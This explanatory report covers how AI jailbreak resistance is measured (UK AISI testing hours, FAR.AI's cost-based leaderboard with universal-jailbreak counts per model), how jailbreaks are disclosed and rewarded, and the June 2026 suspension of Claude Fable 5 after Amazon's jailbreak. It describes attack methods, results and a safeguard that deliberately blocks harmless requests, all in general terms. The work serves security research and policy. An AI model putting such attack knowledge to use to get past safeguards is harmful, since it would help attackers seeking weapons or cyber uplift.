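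Part of that difference arises because the experts used an already public weakness on the earlier system but had to develop a new technique for the later one. The comparison shows that the developer of the later system had closed off the easy routes, which is real progress, but the 7 hours cover only the first discovery. Anyone who later obtained the finished technique could probably use it in minutes, unless the developer had patched it.

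Two systems are also too few to establish an industry-wide trend, and the report found large differences elsewhere. Experts took very different amounts of time to jailbreak two recent models for the same kind of biological request. On a single model, a jailbreak for other kinds of misuse took much less time than one for biology, which developers defend most heavily. The safeguards on open-weight models failed quickly, since an attacker can cheaply train away the refusals and leave out any filters, and the developer can't patch copies already downloaded.

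More capable models weren't noticeably harder to break. In data from a public competition run with Gray Swan, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. UK AISI concluded that resistance depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into building and testing its defences.

In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute's red team had got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. This doesn't show that progress stopped after the earlier 7-hour result, which concerned biology rather than cyber misuse.

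Hours are hard to compare over time for another reason. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk to other researchers, Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, stresses that attackers improve along with defenders. A skilled tester in 2026 has better methods than the same tester had in 2024. If a jailbreak takes seven hours in both years, the later safeguards are probably stronger.

#### What hours without success can show

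When testers find nothing, there is no discovery time to report, but the number of hours still limits how easy a jailbreak can be to find. Suppose people working at a steady level of skill and effort find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of r per hour. The chance that they find none in T hours is

chance of no discovery = e^(−rT)

If the discovery rate r were high, a long search of length T would be very unlikely to end without a jailbreak. The usual 95% upper bound on r is the value that would give a clean result only a 5% chance. Setting the probability of a clean result, e^(−rT), equal to 0.05 gives r = −ln(0.05) ÷ T, which is very close to 3 ÷ T. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

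After 1,000 hours without a discovery, the upper bound is 3 ÷ 1,000, or 0.003 discoveries per hour. The average search would then take at least about 333 hours of similar effort. It could take far longer, or there might be nothing to find, and the test can't show which.

A single attacker can also succeed sooner than average. At a rate of 0.003 per hour, someone who searched for 40 hours would have about an 11% chance of success. If 1,000 equally skilled people each spent one hour on the model after release, they would put in as much work as the entire test and find about three universal jailbreaks. These figures use the highest rate that is still plausible after the clean test, so the true ones may be much lower.

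The calculation assumes that one hour of searching is as good as another. But testers may use up their best ideas early, so the second 500 hours add less information than the first. A technique published after the test can also make the earlier hours of testing almost irrelevant, because nobody had tried it.

The most prominent clean result comes from Anthropic's testing of Claude Fable 5 before its launch in June 2026. Internal teams, the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. None had found a universal jailbreak by June 12, the date of the statement. Anthropic considered the safeguards substantially more effective than those of any previously released model, but acknowledged that every safeguard in the industry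 was vulnerable to narrower jailbreaks.

Anthropic gave a single total for all the testers. If that total was 3,000 hours of comparable work, the average search would take at least about 1,000 hours. This bound is less certain in practice because the total combines teams with different skills, access and aims.

Even so, thousands of hours of testing without a universal jailbreak are strong evidence that Fable 5 was much harder to break than some other systems. If experts could have found one every ten hours on average, as the times for those systems might suggest, the chance of finding none in even 100 hours would have been about 1 in 22,000. The result can't rule out a jailbreak that takes a skilled person several months, or one that depends on an idea none of the testers had.

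### Cost in dollars

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures resistance to jailbreaks by how much an attacker would have to spend. In July 2026 it ran the same attacks on xAI's Grok 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the GPT-5.6 family. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the design.

The researchers assembled 1,500 attacks, mostly from ideas that were already public. They drew 1,000 at random from a very large set of possibilities, and one experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. They wrote 360 harmful requests to test the attacks on, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one area.

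Running every attack on every request and model would have taken more than two million tests, so the testing was done in three rounds. Each attack was first tried on eight requests per area. If it succeeded on at least half of them, it was tried on 24 new requests. If it again succeeded on at least half, it was tried on the full set of 72. Three automated graders checked whether each response complied, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the expected harmful detail.

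Timm and colleagues compared the graders' decisions with human judgements of 600 responses, most of them from earlier versions of the models. The graders counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. The counts below are therefore more likely too low than too high.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
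|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

Without a jailbreak, the four models look much more alike. The researchers also sent each of the 360 requests ten times in plain form, and counted a model as complying with a request if it gave a harmful answer even once. Grok complied with 15 requests, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol with one each, and Fable 5 with none. A buyer who tested the models only with plain requests would have seen little sign of the differences in the table.

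The experienced red-teamer made a large difference on the two weaker models. About 6% of the random attacks were universal on Grok, compared with 77% of those the red-teamer chose. On Gemini, the figures were about 2% and 46%. But the red-teamer's attacks mostly succeeded in the same areas as the random ones, so the red-teamer exploited existing weak points more efficiently but found few new ones.

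Biology was the exception to these poor results, with none of the 1,500 attacks universal on any of the four models, including Grok and Gemini. The previous version of Grok, Grok 4.3, had been vulnerable to ten of the expert's attacks on biology. Its successor was vulnerable to none of them, but in the other four areas it was vulnerable to at least as many attacks as before. This fits UK AISI's finding that developers defend biology best, and shows that a model's overall reputation for safety can hide large gaps between subjects.

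#### How much the dollar figure depends on the method

The costs in the table come from dividing the total spent on a model by the number of universal jailbreaks found. For Grok's cyber safeguards alone, the same approach gives $24, according to FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and has to be confident that it works reliably. Timm and colleagues therefore also made an estimate of this form:

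cost ≈ price per attempt × attacks tried before one works × attempts needed to check each attack

In this version, the attacker tries each attack briefly, runs about 100 attempts on the promising ones and stops at the first that proves reliable. The estimate also gives less credit for near-duplicates. Ten working attacks that are small variations on one idea are in effect one weakness, which takes longer to find than the first of ten separate weaknesses.

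Calculated this way, the cost of breaking Grok's cyber safeguards rises from $24 to $206. Gemini's safeguards cost between $307 and $581 to break in the areas where an attack succeeded. An attacker who skipped the quick trials would need about $6,200 to break Gemini's cyber safeguards. Grok was the cheapest model to break under every method, with Gemini next, so the ranking is much more reliable than the dollar amounts.

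The figure of more than $14,000 comes instead from the rule of three, which Timm and colleagues applied to the search when no attack succeeded. This gave a lower bound of about $14,200. They report the same amount for every model and area where they found no universal jailbreak, including biology on Grok. The amount reflects the size of FAR.AI's search, so it can't show whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to break.

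Under the same rule, if none of 1,000 random attacks succeeds, up to about 0.3% of all possible attacks could still be universal. The researchers put the number of possible attacks at more than 100 million, so the clean result is compatible with about 300,000 working attacks on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, or with none.

A dollar figure also leaves out the attacker's time and the risk of losing an account. It covers payments for using the model and assumes that the attacker has FAR.AI's software. The researchers did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate. Most importantly, they used only fixed attacks, excluding methods that adjust each attempt based on the model's previous response.

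That choice makes the comparison fair and repeatable, since every model faces the same attacks, but it also makes the test easier to pass. In a podcast interview described in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave, who works on the leaderboard at FAR.AI, said it is not meant to be the hardest possible test. FAR.AI calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health" in its own summary.

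### GPT-5.6 Sol under two kinds of test

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of July 13. But UK AISI had already found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of its testing of GPT-5.6, according to the system card OpenAI published on July 9. UK AISI often needed only hours to develop them. Some let the model carry out long tasks on its own, including finding software flaws and developing exploits for them.

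These results are compatible. UK AISI's experts could adapt their attacks and see how the safeguards had judged each attempt, while FAR.AI used fixed attacks. By launch, OpenAI had also worked to reproduce and fix the specific jailbreaks UK AISI had reported, and FAR.AI tested the model after that. Nobody has published a test that changes one of these conditions at a time, so it's unclear which mattered most.

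GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 have identical results in FAR.AI's table, but their results differed in expert testing. UK AISI took part in testing both. It broke GPT-5.6 in every round, whereas no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by June 12. The comparison is not exact, because Anthropic did not publish how many of the testing hours were UK AISI's or how much access it had. It still suggests a real difference in resistance that FAR.AI's fixed attacks were too weak to detect.

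OpenAI's measurements show how narrow a clean result can be. The company tested the best universal jailbreak from its automated search on CyberGym, a software-flaw test. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% for the ordinary model. The jailbreak therefore caused almost no loss of ability, even on tasks that can take hundreds of steps. In contrast, the jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tried on a multi-step task had caused a large loss.

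With all the safeguards active, the same jailbreak at first succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, it succeeded on none, but that result covers only this one attack. UK AISI, which had been attacking the same safeguards by other means, expected further testing to find more jailbreaks like the ones it had reported.

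## How jailbreaks are reported and made public

UK AISI could report its jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 directly to OpenAI because the two were already working together. Most people who find a jailbreak have no such arrangement and have to decide whom to tell, how much to reveal and when to publish. Coordinated disclosure has been the standard way to settle these questions in software security for decades, and most proposals for handling jailbreaks start from it.

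### Coordinated disclosure in software

Under coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the developer first and publishes only after an agreed period for repair, called the embargo. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a program that hospitals use to store patient records. The researcher privately sends the developer a description and usually a proof of concept, which is a short piece of code showing that the flaw is real. The developer reproduces the problem, writes a fix and sends it to customers. Both then publish, so that hospitals know to install the fix and other programmers can check their own products for the same mistake.

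The secrecy keeps attackers from learning of the flaw before a fix exists. The publication deadline gives the maker a reason to write one, since a flaw that no outsider knows about is easy to leave unfixed.

If the flaw affects products from several companies, a coordinator can deal with all of them. The best-known coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which has accepted reports since 1988. It contacts the affected makers, arranges the embargo and publishes an advisory. Its long-standing default is to publish 45 days after the report, whether or not a fix is ready. Some open-source communities allow less time. *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Dahlman, 2026) gives a limit of 14 days for one group of security mailing lists.

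Embargoes can fail, especially when many people know about the flaw. In August 2026 researchers at the security company Wiz used AI models to find a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. News of the flaw leaked in October, before the planned announcement. According to an account on Simon Willison's weblog, another security firm then mistakenly published a video of a working attack, and copies that circulated after the video was deleted helped others develop their own attacks.

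AI also makes it likelier that two people will find the same flaw. Tarreau (2026), an open-source developer writing in the same discussion as Dahlman, said he increasingly treats flaws found with language models as already public. The reasoning is that anyone who asks a model a similar question will probably get a similar result. If other people rediscover a flaw at an average rate of λ per day, then

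chance that the flaw stays secret for t days = e^(−λt)

If others rediscover a jailbreak once every 30 days on average, it has about a 63% chance of staying secret through a 14-day embargo, but only a 5% chance over 90 days.

The same reasoning applies to jailbreaks. FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 by random search would cost about $58, so keeping any single technique secret would do little to protect that model. But testers had spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, so someone who found one and did not publish it could give Anthropic a useful head start.

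### Where jailbreaks differ from software flaws

Rival developers train their models in similar ways and leave similar gaps, so one jailbreak often works on several companies' products. The CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (April 2025) described two techniques that each affected several AI services. The advisory shows that an existing institution can take in a jailbreak report and publish one notice covering many developers, but it is not evidence that the developers fixed the problem.

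It is harder to tell when a jailbreak has been fixed than when a software flaw has. A programmer can often correct the faulty code and confirm that the flaw is gone, but a jailbreak patch usually leaves the capability in place. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. People who set an embargo assume that publication will do little harm after a certain date. If the patch stops only the reported wording, publishing the method could still help someone find a variation that works.

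An unconfirmed complaint alleges that a jailbreak still worked after Anthropic had marked it "resolved". According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news item based on an article in IEEE Spectrum, a researcher working with CERT staff at Carnegie Mellon found seven ways to jailbreak language models, two of which worked on Claude. He reported both to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". Shortly before Anthropic's stock market flotation he retried one, known as Inception, and says that the same prompts still worked and that nobody answered his reports. One of the two jailbreaks in CERT/CC's 2025 advisory is also called Inception. If it is the same one, the technique had been public for 19 months. Anthropic's account is missing, and "resolved" may have meant only that the company had closed the report.

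Developers of hosted models have an advantage over software makers because they can update the model for every user at once. A hospital, by contrast, has to install a software fix itself and may take months to do so. Developers of open-weight models don't have this advantage.

The report can also be dangerous. A researcher can demonstrate many software flaws harmlessly, for example by making the affected program open a calculator. The natural way to prove that a jailbreak works is to show the forbidden answer, and if that answer concerns a biological weapon, every extra copy is a risk. The developer may also need a biologist to judge whether the answer is accurate. Leaked code that exploits a software flaw stops working on any machine with the fix, but a leaked answer remains just as useful after the model is patched.

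Researchers can explain why a jailbreak works without publishing the working prompts. In 2023, Wei and colleagues sent preliminary results to OpenAI and Anthropic and left the prompts for their strongest attacks out of their paper. Other researchers could still use and test their account of why safety training fails, which has proved far more durable than the prompts would have been. A skilled reader might reconstruct some of the missing prompts, so withholding them reduces the danger but does not remove it.

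### What each developer accepts

OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for jailbreaks that get past their biology safeguards. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned its bounty for GPT-5.5 into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. GPT-5.5 left the programme on July 27. OpenAI said the programme would cover its frontier models from GPT-5.6 onwards and that it would tell participants about changes in scope. Applicants state their affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which set the terms in April, applied the NDA to all prompts, model responses, findings and communications.

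Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. It runs on HackerOne, a platform that many companies use to receive reports of flaws. Anthropic gives accepted participants a set of harmful biology questions and free access to a version of its most advanced model with the current classifiers. It decides each payment at its sole discretion, on a sliding scale, using an internal rubric to judge how detailed and accurate the answers are. Participants may tell others that the programme exists and that they are in it, but they need Anthropic's consent to disclose any jailbreak, even a resolved one, or anything about the questions, classifiers or models under test.

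Both companies' bounty terms mention only biology, though commentators sometimes describe the bounties as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Since developers defend biology most heavily, the companies are paying outsiders to search where they are least likely to succeed. That makes sense if biological weapons are the gravest danger, but someone who finds a chemical weapons jailbreak has no obvious place to report it.

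Anthropic treats cyber jailbreaks very differently. When it restored access to Fable 5 at the start of July 2026, it opened a second HackerOne programme for them and said it was setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. The fullest account of the terms is *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), by Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety research nonprofit MATS, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI. They report that anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and can tell other affected developers. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, and the programme covers only Fable 5.

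Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since Anthropic opened the cyber channel after the US government had forced it to suspend Fable 5. The timing supports this explanation, but there is also a substantive reason to treat the two subjects differently. Security researchers already have customs for publishing flaws safely, and defenders can often repair the vulnerabilities a cyber jailbreak exposes, whereas nobody can protect people against a pathogen as quickly.

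Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, the developer of Grok) exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Those programmes cover conventional security problems, such as getting into another user's account. Google says a disclosure programme would not suit jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on the reporting tools inside its products.

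Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those tools. The thumbs-down button lets a user label an answer unsafe but sends no acknowledgement, and the form for reporting unlawful content warns that Google may take no action. Neither had a place to explain a technique rather than complain about a particular answer. They also dispute Google's premise about how long repairs take, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Even if Google is right, it still needs to learn about new techniques, and early warning is more valuable when repairs are slow.

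SpaceXAI takes reports about its models by email. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed a report of a universal jailbreak, including screenshots with redacted evidence of chemical weapon instructions, and received only an automated reply. This was one report, made more than a year ago, but it was about as serious as such a report can be.

| Developer and subject | Where a finder can report | Reward | Can the finder publish? |
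|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | Private bounty, by application | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak | NDA covers all findings |
| Anthropic, biology | Private bounty, by application | Up to $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, cyber (Fable 5) | Open programme | None | Yes, once both sides agree the timing |
| Google DeepMind | Feedback tools inside its products | None | No agreement to sign |
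| SpaceXAI | Email address | None | No agreement to sign |
| Meta | Jailbreaks excluded from any disclosure programme | None | No agreement to sign |

Broader safety ratings can miss these differences. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers, gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind the same C+ for risk assessment in its Summer 2026 index, although only OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks. Meta received a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−.

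### The dispute over non-disclosure agreements

A researcher might find a jailbreak that gets biological weapons information from both Claude and GPT-5.6. If she joins Anthropic's bounty programme and reports it there, she needs Anthropic's consent to disclose it outside the programme, which may include telling OpenAI. If she joins both companies' programmes, she has to reconcile two agreements. If neither accepts her, she can look for a personal contact at each company, keep the jailbreak to herself or post it online, where malicious people could use it before anyone patches it.

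Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that publishing a jailbreak too early could cause serious harm, but they object to nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) with no end date. Such agreements keep governments and customers from learning how often outsiders defeat the safeguards and how quickly developers respond. They also remove the pressure of a publication deadline. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that NDAs in bug bounties for ordinary software have already started to erode coordinated disclosure, to the annoyance of many security researchers.

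Anthropic gives only one reason in its public terms, "to protect Program confidentiality". There are better reasons. If the test questions leaked, later participants could prepare answers to them, and the programme would no longer test whether a jailbreak is universal. Details of the classifiers would also help attackers. Jailbreaks may be worth keeping secret even after a fix, because a patch that stops one technique may not stop similar ones.

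But the last argument is also a reason against permanent secrecy. If the complaint about Inception is accurate, a developer had marked a jailbreak as resolved when it still worked. The public heard of it because the researcher was free to speak. Under the terms of the biology bounty, he would have needed Anthropic's permission. None of these reasons requires hiding the number of successful reports or the time taken to deal with them, and neither figure would help an attacker much.

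Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore want agreements that cover prompts and harmful answers, but allow researchers to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They would add exceptions for telling governments and other affected developers. They also want programmes to run all year and cover more kinds of harm, and companies to exchange jailbreak data regularly.

They also want developers to grade jailbreaks by public rubrics and allow appeals to an independent expert, with published totals showing how often management overrules the expert. Developers now decide for themselves how serious a reported jailbreak is, often by unpublished criteria, and have an interest in a low grade because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Gleave says that developers do listen to FAR.AI but dispute its severity ratings and set their own repair schedules.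 Barton-Cooper and Gleave also support the severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that Anthropic and several partners had recently published, and want other developers to join that work.

The evidence that developers underrate reports is mostly personal experience and an argument from incentives. Stronger evidence would be hard to collect while the NDAs are in force. Both writers also have an interest in the outcome, since Barton-Cooper finds jailbreaks and Gleave's organisation tests models for developers and governments. Their account of the written terms is easier to check, and the companies' own pages confirm the most important point, the ban on disclosure after a fix.

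Liability may be another reason for silence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a 2024 warning by legal scholars that a developer's written record of its model's risks could later help injured people prove negligence. A company with that worry might prefer not to acknowledge a jailbreak report. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that it explains any particular unanswered message, and a disorganised inbox would also leave messages unanswered.

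Secrecy may also deter the people the bounties are meant to attract. When OpenAI announced the GPT-5.5 bounty, commenters on the technology forum Hacker News objected that participants would have no recourse if the company rejected a submission, and one who was interested in the work balked at signing. A few comments can't show how many skilled testers stay away. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has warned that without legitimate and well-paid channels, someone might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

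### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to do for jailbreaks what CERT/CC does for software flaws. A researcher would submit a technique once, after an identity check. Specialists would test whether the jailbroken model's answers were accurate and grade the jailbreak on a common scale. The clearinghouse would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and start a limited embargo. Afterwards the researcher could publish with credit and collect a reward from a fund that the developers pay into. The clearinghouse would also publish figures on the number and severity of jailbreaks and how long each model's developer took to fix them.

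This would solve the problem of the researcher with two agreements and give small developers the same warning as large ones. But the clearinghouse would hold working jailbreaks and the dangerous answers they produced, which would make it an attractive target for thieves. Notifying everyone at once would also increase the number of people who could leak a technique, as happened with the PHP flaw. The clearinghouse's only way to make a developer repair anything would be to publish when the embargo ended, and it could hardly publish the full details of a biological weapons jailbreak that still worked. It could name the model and say that a serious jailbreak remained unrepaired, without revealing the method.

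In July 2026, academics at six US universities, including MIT and Stanford, released an early version of such a system. The tool, FLARE-AI, has public source code and sends reports of AI flaws directly to CERT/CC for coordination. It helps with the practical problem of finding the right recipient, and it uses an institution that developers already know. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that whether it leads to fixes depends on developers' willingness to take part.

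The companies can also share jailbreaks among themselves. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an information-sharing agreement for its members, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A developer that learns of a jailbreak could use the agreement to warn a competitor privately. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to disclose how much its members use the arrangement. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell how active it is. A company that has signed an NDA with a researcher may be free to pass on a finding that the researcher can't. Anthropic's terms, for example, allow it to share or publish everything participants submit, as long as this serves its safety research or a related purpose.

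### Legal protection for researchers

Even researchers who report a jailbreak carefully can face penalties, because trying to obtain harmful answers usually breaks the developer's terms of use. The developer could close their accounts or, in principle, take legal action. A safe harbour is a developer's promise to do neither when someone tests in good faith and follows agreed rules.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues called for AI developers to promise good-faith researchers two protections: a legal safe harbour from lawsuits and a technical one from losing their accounts. Losing an account is more likely than being sued and could end a project suddenly. The technical safe harbour is difficult to provide because a developer's monitoring system receives the same suspicious prompts from researchers as from criminals. Longpre and colleagues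 suggested that independent institutions could vet researchers in advance, or that developers could offer a fair appeal after a suspension.

A second paper by Longpre and colleagues, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), extended the idea to reporting. It proposed standard forms for reporting AI flaws, broad disclosure programmes with safe harbours, and shared infrastructure for sending one report to every affected company. FLARE-AI does much of what the last proposal describes.

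Bounty participants have some protection because the developer has authorised their testing. Other researchers have less. Many ordinary security programmes put jailbreaks outside their scope, so their safe harbours may not cover jailbreaks. For example, HackerOne's record of Anthropic's former disclosure programme, which has since moved to a new one, marks the platform's general safe harbour as applying but has no entry for its separate AI safe harbour. An empty field in a closed programme's record is weak evidence of Anthropic's current position, but such uncertainty may be enough to deter a researcher weighing the risk of sending a report.

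### A technique that nobody else has seen

In July 2026 Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous researcher known for posting jailbreaks of new models soon after their release, said he had a technique that worked on all major models and was withholding it. No developer or independent tester has publicly confirmed the claim.

The claim is strong if "effective" means universal in UK AISI's sense, because it would then have to hold for Fable 5, and Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak for that model on June 30. It is much easier to believe if "effective" means only that the technique gets some forbidden answers from each model.

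An earlier claim by the same researcher is a reason for caution. In June he claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic examined his examples and replied that some had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. However, Anthropic was judging a claim against its own product, and its June reply is not evidence about a different technique in July.

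If the technique works, withholding it was safer for the public, but it also means that developers can't patch the weakness it exploits. The existing channels offer him poor options, because the biology bounties would require an NDA with each company and Anthropic's cyber programme covers only one model. A trusted third party could settle privately whether the technique works by running it on each model with a fixed set of requests, then publishing which models failed without saying how. Until someone does that, the announcement is weak evidence about the developers' safeguards.

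### Legal duties to report

The main laws on advanced AI require developers to report certain incidents, but a jailbreak alone will usually not meet the threshold for reporting.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them adversarially and to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident mainly by its consequences, such as a death, serious damage to health or property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer would have to report such an event if a jailbreak of its model contributed to it, but would probably not have to report a working jailbreak it received from a researcher if there was no sign that anyone had misused it.

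California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has a similar gap because its definition of a critical safety incident doesn't include a user's discovery of a way past the safeguards. The definition does include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized and certain cases of a model escaping control or deceiving its developer. Developers of frontier models must report these incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

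These thresholds spare regulators from sorting through every minor jailbreak, but a government may first hear of a major one after someone has used it. A duty to report universal jailbreaks for the most dangerous subjects would fill this gap with far fewer reports than a duty to report every jailbreak, although regulators would first need a workable test of severity.

In the United States, the federal executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities across government agencies, and Anthropic has said it will take part. Anthropic has separately promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can test them. It presents these as its own commitments, and it decides which jailbreaks count as significant. The government also learns of jailbreaks from sources other than the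 developer. The report that led it to act against Fable 5 that June came from researchers at Amazon.

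## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US government imposed export controls that led the company to withdraw the model worldwide. Amazon had reported a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor but officials considered a threat to national security. Developers and governments had no shared standard for judging the jailbreak's severity.

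| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| Within days | Pliny the Liberator claims to have jailbroken Fable 5, and Anthropic disputes it |
| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive tells the US Treasury secretary about a jailbreak his researchers found |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic withdraws both models for all users |
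| June 26 | The department lets Mythos 5 return to more than 100 US institutions |
| June 30 | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

### The launch and the first claim of a jailbreak

According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government several times that it would release Fable 5, and officials had not objected. A week before the launch, President Donald Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary system for federal vetting of advanced models before release. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites several sources who said the government had made clear to Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the order's first test case.

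Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous researcher who announced a more general technique in July, made the first public claim of a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that he posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what he said was the model's system prompt. Anthropic replied that he had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which is possible with nearly every language model, and that this had not disabled the classifiers. The company also reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce truly dangerous content.

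The two sides were partly using different definitions of "jailbreak". In the broad sense, overcoming the model's trained refusals is enough, even if the classifiers still work. Anthropic used the word only for techniques that defeat its core safeguards and give meaningful help with, for example, a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. By that definition, screenshots are weak evidence until someone checks whether the answers are useful. Only Anthropic reported checking this, and it was defending its own product.

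### What Amazon's technique produced

Amazon's researchers found their jailbreak in the week of the launch and promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), a reconstruction of the events for Fortune. It is unclear why the researchers were testing the model. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback. Amazon has said only that governments often consult it about security risks. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little financial reason to exaggerate the problem.

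According to Anthropic, the technique got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic published this account after reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government for more than two weeks. In its first statement, on June 12, it had said that the technique was essentially to ask the model to fix the flaws in a particular codebase.

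The fullest outside description comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. In Luta's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had deliberately planted flaws. She told the Washington Examiner that they found no new vulnerabilities in real software (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*). Turning the model's output into test scripts also took several manual steps.

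Such a test can show that the safeguards let through a kind of work they were supposed to block. It is much weaker evidence of what the jailbroken model could do to a real target, because a catalogued flaw may have been described in the model's training data and a planted flaw may be easy to spot.

#### The comparison with weaker models

Anthropic then tested whether other models could do the same work. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight Chinese model, all identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could produce the one exploit demonstration, including the small, inexpensive Claude Haiku 4.5 and seven others. If those results are right, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost no uplift, because other models provided the same help without a jailbreak.

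The result fits the scores in Anthropic's system card, where Mythos 5 clearly outperformed Opus 4.8 only at turning flaws into attacks. Amazon's researchers mostly got the model to identify known or planted flaws. The exploit demonstration went beyond identifying flaws, but Haiku 4.5 can complete the same task, so the demonstration is weak evidence about the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart.

Anthropic ran this comparison itself and had much to gain from the result. The comparison covers only the answers in Amazon's report, so it can't show what the same technique would have produced if the researchers had pursued harder targets. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, while Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the model's full cyber abilities. The published details support Anthropic, because nothing in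 them resembles a full attack, but they all come from Anthropic or an expert it chose. The officials who made the broader claim have not published evidence for it.

Amazon's technique counted as a jailbreak partly because Fable 5 was unusually strict. Anthropic had given the model a large safety margin, meaning that its classifiers deliberately blocked some requests that were probably harmless in order to miss fewer harmful ones. According to Anthropic, the technique unlocked a task within that margin. GPT-5.5 would have done the same work when asked, so there would have been no jailbreak to report. Counting jailbreaks without checking what they unlock therefore penalises the developer that blocks the most.

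### From one report to a worldwide withdrawal

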